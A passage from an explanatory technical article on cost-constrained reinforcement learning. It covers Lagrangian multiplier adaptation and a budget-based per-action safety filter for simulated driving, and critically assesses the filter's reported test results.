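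With η = 1 and one update per repair, the multiplier takes about 1,560 repairs to climb from 2.5 to 65, and over that period the agent falls about 62 repairs short of its target. If the target were 87.5%, no policy could meet it after the change, and the multiplier would grow without limit. The method also requires feedback on whether each repair worked, which an operator may get late or not at all.

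### A threshold for each action

A long-run average does nothing for a single episode that is already going badly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a filter that turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action. With a budget $B$ for $T$ steps and a cost of $C_t$ so far, the threshold is

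$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\;g_t,\qquad 0<g_t\le 1 .$$

The fraction is the remaining budget per remaining step. The method is for simulated driving, and the factor $g_t$ lowers the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action with a cost above the threshold, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

If every action respects its threshold, the total cost stays within $B$. With $R$ units of budget and $k$ steps left, an action costs at most $R/k$, so at least $R(1-1/k)$ remains, which is never negative. Tomashevskiy's theorem also requires the thresholds to add up to about $B$ or less, a condition this argument doesn't need. The thresholds often add up to more. With $B=4$, four steps, $g_t=1$ and no spending, they are 1, 1.33, 2 and 4, which total 8.33.

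The filter is stricter than a mask because it spreads use of the budget over the whole episode. A repair agent with a budget of 4 and four steps could not follow a weak attempt with a strong one, because the threshold would still be 1. It would make four weak attempts and repair 87.0% of faults instead of 88%. But the filter prevents the agent from using up its whole budget halfway through the episode, as Jeong and colleagues' base stations can.

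Like a mask, the filter works only if the cost of an action is known in advance and there is always an alternative below the threshold. In the driving tests, cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the road edge, and the fallback is the action with the lowest predicted risk. If other vehicles box the car in, it may have no action below the threshold. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes a check over a longer horizon. Before each action, the system simulates that action followed by a learned safety policy, adds a margin for model errors, and allows the action only if all the resulting paths avoid failure.

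Tomashevskiy tested the filter on merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, with four levels of change in the traffic. The same trained policy crashed in 8.2% of cases without the filter and 0.7% with it. The filter was less effective when traffic conditions changed. Averaged over the four tasks, the collision rate with the filter rose from 0.15% in stable traffic to about 1% at the highest level of change. For merging at that level, the filter lowered the collision rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

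The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published tables appear to contain copying errors. For merging without the filter, collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 reappear as minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92, and nearly all the reported spreads are identical for collision rate, proximity risk and distance. The tests also didn't include a filter with a fixed threshold, so they can't show whether linking the threshold to the budget helped. The results don't compare total cost, which the filter is meant to limit, with the budget.
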